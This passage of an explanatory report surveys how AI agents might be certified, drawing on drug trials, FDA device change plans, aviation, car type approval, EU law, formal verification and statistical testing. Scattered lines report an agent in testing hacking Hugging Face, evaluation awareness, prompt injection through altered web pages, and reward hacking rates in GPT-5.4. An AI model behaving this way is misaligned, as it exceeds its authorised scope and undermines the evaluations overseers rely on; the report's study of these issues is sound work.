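Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and designed its main trial around this one risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain how the company chose the size. They assumed a normal rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants per year and 102 days of observation per infant across three doses. For 60,000 infants, the expected number of cases was

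60,000 × (102 / 365) × 0.0005 ≈ 8

Merck set the minimum at 60,000 participants, with further groups of 10,000 to be added if the results were unclear. To pass, the trial had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine multiplied the risk by no more than 10. With eight cases, no more than four could be in the vaccinated half. Even a four-four split would not rule out a risk about five times the normal one.

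An independent board also reviewed cases as they came in and could recommend stopping the trial. It looked separately at the first week after each dose, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, while a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered a warning in 85% or 91% of runs, depending on which CDC study supplied the pattern. Staff contacted families on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose and completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants.

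The trial enrolled about 70,000 infants and found a similar risk in both halves. *Vaccines and Preventable Diseases* reports that a competing vaccine, Rotarix, also showed no increased risk in a trial of more than 60,000. Surveillance in several countries then found a smaller risk, which NEJM Journal Watch puts at 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two vaccines. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had between a third of an extra case and about two. The larger trials could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but they could not detect one this small.

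Companies often promise further studies as part of an approval, but many do not deliver them on time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out studies after approval and had submitted another 8 for review. A regulator has more leverage before approval, when the company cannot yet sell the product.

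### Medical devices that change after approval

Manufacturers bring most medical devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The riskiest devices need their own evidence. In both cases, the manufacturer must normally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change, so a developer who wanted to improve a device every few months would face a review each time.

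A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for a range of future updates along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, as does the August 2025 edition. In these, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release any update that fits the description and passes the tests, without a new submission.

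One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors patients' vital signs in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it to produce fewer false alarms. The manufacturer can release the updated program if it produces significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original's. If retraining also enables the program to predict instability, the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

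The limits in the other examples are similar. A program that analyses skin lesions may be extended to new smartphones if their cameras meet the specification in the plan, but not to thermal cameras or to use by patients instead of doctors. A manufacturer that changes the reference standard used to judge a ventilator program has departed from its test protocol, so it also needs a new submission, even though the plan allowed the update itself. Selling a device after such a departure can lead to seizure or an injunction.

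Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss of sensitivity to one percentage point. If each update were compared only with the previous one and allowed to be one point less sensitive, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points even though each one passed.

A plan for an AI agent could work in much the same way. The developer might get advance approval to retrain the agent for speed if each new version completes 30,000 fresh tasks without leaving its authorised scope. Giving the agent access to a payment system would fall outside the plan. A fixed standard like this would be easier to enforce than a requirement that each version be no worse than the original. Suppose the original fails on 1 task in 10,000 and the update on 2. Testing each on 30,000 tasks would produce about 3 failures for the original and 6 for the update. If the two were equally good and had nine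 failures between them, the update would still have six or more about a quarter of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the update is worse.

A plan protects only the behaviours that the manufacturer measures. The intensive-care program does one job and is judged mainly by two figures, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on any subject. A developer who tests for speed and scope may not notice that the model has become worse at refusing dangerous requests. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer happened to notice the new ability. An approved plan for a general model would need a broad set of tests for behaviours that the update was not meant to change.

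### The FDA's position on monitoring AI devices

The FDA has not yet decided how manufacturers should monitor AI devices in use. In its guidance on change control plans, it asks them questions such as how they will track injuries by software version, detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and decide when to return devices to an earlier version. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies and hospitals what they already do. It noted that many AI devices are evaluated only with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Some manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes Olympus, an endoscope maker, as favouring the quality management systems that companies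 already run.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or produces images. FDA (2026) suggests assessing such a device partly as medical schools assess doctors, by testing its knowledge and then confirming that it performs well in practice. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. Checking performance in practice could include shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, tests might also examine whether a device stays within its stated purpose. This is similar to testing whether an agent stays within its scope.

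Many of these devices run on a general model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may therefore have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The FDA's paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. Comments on it closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice.

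The paper's most consequential question, as described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is one the agency is still considering: whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. RotaShield offers some support for this, since surveillance caught a harm that the trials could not. But relying more on monitoring is reasonable only for failures that someone will notice. RotaShield's harm was bowel obstruction, which sends an infant to hospital, where a doctor can diagnose and report it. A plausible but wrong answer from a medical chatbot may go unreported, and the FDA acknowledges that some users will not recognise an error.

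### Aircraft: certifying a design and keeping it safe

Aviation authorities certify a design, called a type, and then check that each aircraft conforms to it. The manufacturer and the authority first agree on a certification basis, a list of the requirements that apply to the design. They also agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each requirement, through analysis, ground tests or flight tests. The authority issues the type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets them all.

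For large airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours. Engineers instead use the design to show that the aircraft meets the requirement. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can keep the aircraft safe, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. For ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code.

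Learned systems undermine both methods. No section of a neural network corresponds to a single requirement, and two copies of the same network are not independent, because an image that misleads one will mislead the other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and check that the model performs well on data it has not seen. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed rules based on this approach. The proposals cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. They leave out more autonomous systems, so they would not cover an AI agent that acts for hours without supervision, even one that flies aircraft.

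Continuing airworthiness is the work of keeping aircraft safe in service. Airlines and manufacturers report faults, and the aviation authority can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator to inspect or repair the affected part. A major change to the design needs a new or amended approval. This depends on someone recognising that a change is important, and a small amount of new software in a familiar product is easy to underestimate. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

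*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar regime for AI and cites the safety record of US commercial aviation as evidence that certification works. It counts two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and predates the collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67. The record is still very good, but besides design certification it depends on pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation, most of which have no equivalent yet for AI agents.

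### Cars: from self-certification to automated driving

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. The regulator can investigate defects and require recalls, as it has done over driverless cars and school buses. Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. Their rules come largely from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body.

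UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, was the first UN rule to allow type approval of a system that takes over the driving. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads and, since it was amended, allows speeds up to 130 km/h. The system must pass tests on a track and on public roads, and an auditor examines how the manufacturer manages safety. The car must record when the system was driving, and the manufacturer must watch for safety problems once the cars are on the road.

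UN Regulation 156 separately covers software updates. A manufacturer must keep an identifiable record of the software relevant to each approval, check before every update whether it affects an approved feature, and go back to the approval authority if it does. Developers of AI agents could adopt the record-keeping with little effort, and customers need to know which version is running to tell whether a certificate still applies.

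A broader regulation would cover automated driving beyond motorways. It would require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe), audits, tests, and monitoring and reporting once the system is in use. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote scheduled for June. Until the broader regulation takes effect, the narrow one on lane keeping remains the main UN route to approval for self-driving cars. The UN rules started with one behaviour on the simplest roads and have expanded as evidence accumulated.

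### How eight fields balance testing and monitoring

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* uses case studies by outside experts to compare eight fields. Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and their tests are often used to find weaknesses rather than to decide whether a product may be sold. Genome editing and nanoscience have no single approach because their risks depend heavily on the application.

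The differences make sense given how quickly each kind of result becomes outdated. A wing that withstands a load this year will withstand it next year if nobody alters the design, but a network that resists this year's attacks may fail against next year's. Bank stress tests have the same problem. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

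An agent's tendency to stay within its scope is like the wing when the agent does ordinary tasks, but like the network when it works on web pages that attackers can alter, because a test there covers only the attacks known at the time. A certificate could set different expiry dates for these two parts of the operating domain.

The experts also told Microsoft that pharmaceutical regulation can involve a trade-off between testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The unfinished follow-up studies are consistent with this. Microsoft sells AI products and would have to comply with any strict rules, so its preference for flexible ones is unsurprising. Still, its three conditions for a useful test are sensible whether rules are strict or flexible: testers should specify what they are measuring and why, follow common standards, and explain what the results mean for a decision.

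### What EU law borrows

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of these steps to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include agents that screen job applicants, but probably not agents that book business trips. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. If the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessor, as many medical devices do, that assessor also examines the AI.

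The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas a provider who assesses its own system under the Act also decides which future changes are exempt from reassessment.

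After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

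General-purpose models, on which most agents run, have separate rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to demand information or order a recall. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories with the most capable models must evaluate the risks before release, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to monitor the model. They must also repeat the full assessment if their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way products use the model changes substantially.

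The last of these triggers is better suited to AI agents than a rule based only on changes to the model. If a developer assessed a model as a chatbot and then connected it to customers' email and bank accounts, the Code would call for a new assessment even though the weights were the same. But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the result before release, so the developer still decides whether its own model is acceptable.

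### Should frontier AI need a licence?

Some researchers want approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

*Certified Safe* argues partly from the history of drugs. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, which nobody required it to test. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Developers who choose their own tests for AI models could make the same kind of mistake.

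Two research institutes have also drawn lessons for AI from the FDA. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended checking models throughout development and placing the burden of proving safety on developers. AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stressed that the drug system also produces information, because it requires companies to generate evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect or share. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company expects most of its future profit from products that still need approval, so it has good reason to satisfy the regulator even when a test is costly.

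*Certified Safe* sets out how a licence could work, following the FAA's procedure:

- A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computing power applies for permission, with estimates of the model's abilities and details of its security.
- During training, the regulator specifies the requirements for release, and the developer proposes an experiment to demonstrate each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
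- If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

This would fit the running example fairly well, with the limit of 1 in 10,000 as the requirement and the 30,000 failure-free tasks as the experiment. The proposal is less convincing as a way to certify a model as safe in general because, as its author acknowledges, nobody has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

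Carpenter and Ezell raise this objection in more detail. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. For frontier AI, some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone. Evaluation awareness can also make test results misleading. Both problems are reasons to limit what a licence certifies. Just as the FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, a regulator could license an agent for named tasks on evidence about named behaviours, and leave unknown harms to monitoring.

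The other objections concern what the licence would cover and who would hold it. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or put it inside a larger system, and each change may alter its risks. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes would count as a new product. A change control plan covers only the developer's own changes. A customer who connects an agent to a bank account may know more about the risk than the developer, but have less expertise and no access to the details of the model. A workable scheme would probably need one approval for the model and another for sensitive uses of it, which would add cost and could let the developer and the customer blame each other.

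Enforcement would be easier for large models than for small ones, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect an unlicensed attempt. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this control, and modifying an existing model already takes far less. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing, but they recommend experimenting with other forms of regulation and improving the tests first. This seems reasonable, since many of the FDA's methods took decades to develop.

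The biggest difference between AI and drugs is that AI can do harm before it is sold. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone, but thieves can copy a model's weights, and a developer can use an unreleased model inside the company. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a licence required only for sale would not have prevented it. For this reason, *Certified Safe* begins its controls before training and lists unauthorised internal use among the hardest problems to police. Outsiders can see large training runs, but a regulator would need access to the company's records to know how it was using the finished model.

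## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

A test of 30,000 tasks covers 30,000 inputs, and a certifier has to infer what happens on all the others. A mathematical proof shows that the network's output stays inside a stated safe set for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. The failure rate within the region is zero, so the certificate does not need to specify a tolerated failure rate. However, somebody has to write both the region and the safe set as formulas, and the proof does not cover inputs outside the region.

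Formal verification uses computer programs called verifiers to find such proofs. A verifier proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

### How a verifier proves a bound

Most of the networks in this field combine sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

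y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose a developer claims that y is at most 0.6 for every x between 0 and 1. Bound propagation tries to prove this by passing the whole range of x through the network. The first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second output range from the first puts y between −0.5 and 1. Since 1 is more than 0.6, this neither proves nor refutes the claim. The upper bound is loose because it assumes that the first ReLU outputs 1 while the second outputs 0. The first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5, so no single x gives both.

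Branch-and-bound splits the region and repeats the analysis on each part. Here the natural split is at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 0.5, the second ReLU is zero, so y equals x and cannot exceed 0.5. Above 0.5, both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Since y never exceeds 0.5 on either part, the claim is true.

The upper half of that argument needs algebra as well as ranges. Plain interval arithmetic on x from 0.5 to 1 still allows y to reach 1, because it bounds the two terms separately even though both contain the same x. It would have to split that half into five pieces to lower the bound to 0.6. Modern verifiers avoid this by carrying linear formulas through the network. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5, and the proof needs no split. Real networks usually need both good linear bounds and many splits.

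Each ReLU can be on or off, so in the worst case a verifier has to split a network with 300 ReLUs into 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, after their verifier had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled the rest.

### Collision avoidance for drones

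Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice had been stored in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, namely "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such a test cannot rule out a bad answer in an encounter that was not simulated.

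The researchers checked ten properties, some on one network and some on most of the 45. Out of 171 combinations of property and network, the verifier proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Checking one property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

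Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned a single rule, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later decided that the rule was wrong and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The remaining refutation showed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. A certifier therefore has to examine the formula that expresses a rule as carefully as the proof, since the proof of a formula that is too weak would be valid and give no warning.

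Verifiers have improved a great deal since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The full set takes at most six hours, so a developer who retrained these networks could check every property again overnight. This would make change control much easier than it is for a drug or an aircraft.

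The proofs do not establish that following the advice prevents collisions, because that also depends on the sensors, how the aircraft move and what the other aircraft does. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition's main track contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It proved 59% of the properties, refuted 35% and left 6% undecided. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of questions. The parameters in the table are a network's weights.

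| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
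| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares depend on how hard the people who proposed each set chose to make it, so they do not measure how safe networks are in general. They do show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier proved every proposed property of a network with 138 million parameters, partly because the properties concerned small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. It left more than a third of the properties of vision transformers unresolved, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller.

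The result for transformers matters most for AI agents, since large language models are transformers. A transformer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products badly. The proposers had simplified the two test networks, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The questions allowed each pixel value to change by only 1 part in 255. The proposers had also removed the easiest cases, so the verifier would do better on a random sample. Language models are still far larger than these networks, with billions of parameters. The team behind NeuralSAT, the verifier in fourth place, has begun work on methods for large GPT models.

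Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One competition benchmark uses networks trained this way to classify small photographs into ten classes. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2 parts in 255 classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and was provably correct under every allowed change for 66%. For another network, trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

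Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which made a single error. One cause is rounding, since a proof about exact numbers may not hold on a computer that rounds them. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The competition results don't show whether those proofs are sound, because the proposers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples. There is reason for doubt, since ACT gave ten wrong results on other sets.

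The verifier in second place, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A certifier would still want more evidence, because a claimed proof currently has to be taken largely on trust, whereas a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

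### Randomised smoothing

Another method, randomised smoothing, scales to larger classifiers by giving up certainty. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can move the input before that answer could change.

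Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The original answer must still win as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

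R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn one value from black to white and stay within R. An attacker who changed all of the roughly 150,000 values in a standard test photograph equally could change each by only about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

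The certificate is statistical because the developer has to estimate p from samples. If about 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. Showing that p is at least 0.9999 takes about 30,000 copies, a hundred times as many, but increases the radius only from 1.16 to 1.86.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A company that certified the smoothed version but sold the original, to avoid running the network hundreds of times per answer, would be selling an uncertified product. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

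### Why staying within scope resists proof

The ACAS Xu properties are short formulas about distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a comparable formula for "outside the authorised scope" that covers everything an agent might read and every tool it might call. Parts of the scope are easy to formalise, such as a ceiling of $4,000 or a list of permitted tools. A rule that the agent must stop when a supplier's bank details change is harder to formalise, because the change may arrive as a form, an email or a scanned letter, and a verifier would need a formula that picks out all such messages and no others.

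SafeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. Its proposers took sentences from two collections, one for detecting when users ask if they are talking to a robot and one of medical queries. For each sentence, they generated variants with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those numbers. The task is to prove or refute that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases, proving 39% and refuting 61%.

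Neither a counterexample nor a proof applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the whole box, but a user may phrase the request in a way that nobody generated and that falls outside it. The proof also leaves out the language model that turned the words into numbers, which is by far the larger network. Smoothing has the same weakness, because a short inserted instruction can completely change the instructions an agent reads on a web page, and the altered page would fall outside any small radius around the original.

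An agent also acts many times in a row, and its earlier actions can change what it reads later by affecting files, accounts and other people. A proof about the whole task therefore needs a model of how that environment responds, and it holds only for the environment in the model. If the model assumes that only employees can edit the company wiki, the proof does not cover edits by an attacker who has broken in.

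### Proving the output or using a world model

One answer to these problems is to check each output instead of verifying the network itself. An agent could submit every payment as a structured request, and a short conventional program could compare the amount with the limit and the account number with the one on file. Engineers can prove that such a program never releases a payment above $4,000 or to an unlisted account, whatever the agent requests. This proof remains valid however much the network is retrained, unlike a proof about its weights.

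This is probably the best evidence available to a customer who wants to avoid bad payments. But it certifies the software around the model, not the model's built-in behaviour, and it covers only rules that a program can check. For example, no simple comparison can determine whether an email to a colleague reveals more than the user wanted.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a more ambitious programme with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but where feasible it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more possible effects than will occur.

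Small versions of this already work. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a controller for a four-rotor drone. Its proposers trained a second small network to imitate the drone's physics, joined the two networks, and asked whether the controller keeps the drone stable from a range of starting states. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 questions, proving 68 and refuting 12. In a set on adaptive cruise control, it proved 34 properties and refuted 16. The drone proofs cover only the imitated physics, so someone still has to measure how closely the imitation matches a real drone.

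For richer environments, the programme is still largely a proposal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn a world model from experience and build alongside it a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work measuring the error this simplification introduces. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

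The main disagreement is therefore over whether anyone can build a good enough world model. An agent's authorised scope is a more promising case than most, because much of an agent's environment is software. File permissions and payment limits follow written rules that engineers could put into a model with little guesswork. The people who send the agent messages are harder to model because they follow no such rules, and some of them will look for whatever the model left out.

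## Statistical tests before release

Nobody can yet write most built-in behaviours as formulas that a verifier could check, so developers test a sample of cases and infer how the system will behave on the rest. This works only if they draw the sample properly. TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that inspects and certifies products, has worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019 on rules for testing machine learning systems this way. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out the principle behind TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate.

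### Functional trustworthiness

Nessler and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a kitchen knife that its maker has developed on apples, broccoli and watermelons. The knife does not cut one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers, and usually fails outside the kitchen. A buyer would want to know how likely it is to fail on a vegetable during cooking in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably differ for a restaurant, or for a household in China.

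The developer therefore has to define the application domain as a procedure for drawing one random case at a time. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible X-ray image, but a developer can specify the machine, the patient's position and the population to draw patients from. For an AI agent, the procedure might be to pick a random customer and a random working day, then take one of that customer's tasks from that day, with the tools that were connected. A list of typical tasks would not be enough, because it leaves out how often each one comes up.

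Nessler and colleagues derive the minimum performance from a risk analysis. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable and sets the requirement as the failure rate that follows from it. In ordinary engineering, an analyst often works in the opposite direction, taking a component's failure rate as given and calculating the risk.

Finally, the developer tests the finished model on independent random cases from the domain. No information about these cases may have reached the training process, even through an engineer's memory. This rules out a fixed test set, since developers would soon learn the contents of any set used to decide certification. A tester may draw critical cases more often than they occur, as long as the calculation corrects for it. For example, a tester who draws web pages altered by attackers at ten times their natural frequency could give each one a tenth of the weight.

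TÜV AUSTRIA, where Doms manages AI services, sells the kind of assessment that Nessler and colleagues want the EU to make compulsory. But their statistical argument is standard and addresses a real weakness. They complained that the 2023 draft of the AI Act required a lot of documentation but set no level of quality that a test could confirm.

### What the auditors found in practice

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) restricted the first version of the certificate to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Auditors have since applied the certificate's criteria to several systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers commonly let test data leak into training, define the domain inadequately, neglect biases and fail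 to check whether inputs drift over time.

Data leakage can happen by accident. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and a developer divides the scans at random, the same patient may appear in both the training and test data. The model can then score well by recognising patients. Winter and colleagues also list a mistake with oversampling, which means duplicating rare examples so that a model learns from them. A developer who duplicates the examples before dividing the data may test the model on exact copies of examples it was trained on.

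A tester cannot draw a random case from a poorly defined domain. "Customer emails", for example, does not specify which languages count or whether the emails have attachments. Two testers could both follow this definition and measure different failure rates for the same model.

Testing many models raises the chance that one over the limit will pass by luck, which Schweighofer and colleagues discuss as the problem of multiple comparisons. A model whose failure rate is just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. A developer who tests 20 such models, each on fresh data, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A certificate should therefore state how many versions the developer tested.

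Outsiders cannot easily check how strictly TÜV AUSTRIA applies these principles. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the audit catalogue is not public and the 2021 paper only summarises it, so other auditors cannot use it to certify a model.

### Taking the sample from real use

One direct way to define a domain is to reuse what people have already asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the two sets of misbehaviour rates.

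Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with an existing OpenAI test, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test was right 54% of the time. The OpenAI test uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Such prompts help find faults but are a poor guide to how often those faults will occur.

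Predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer did not intend. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

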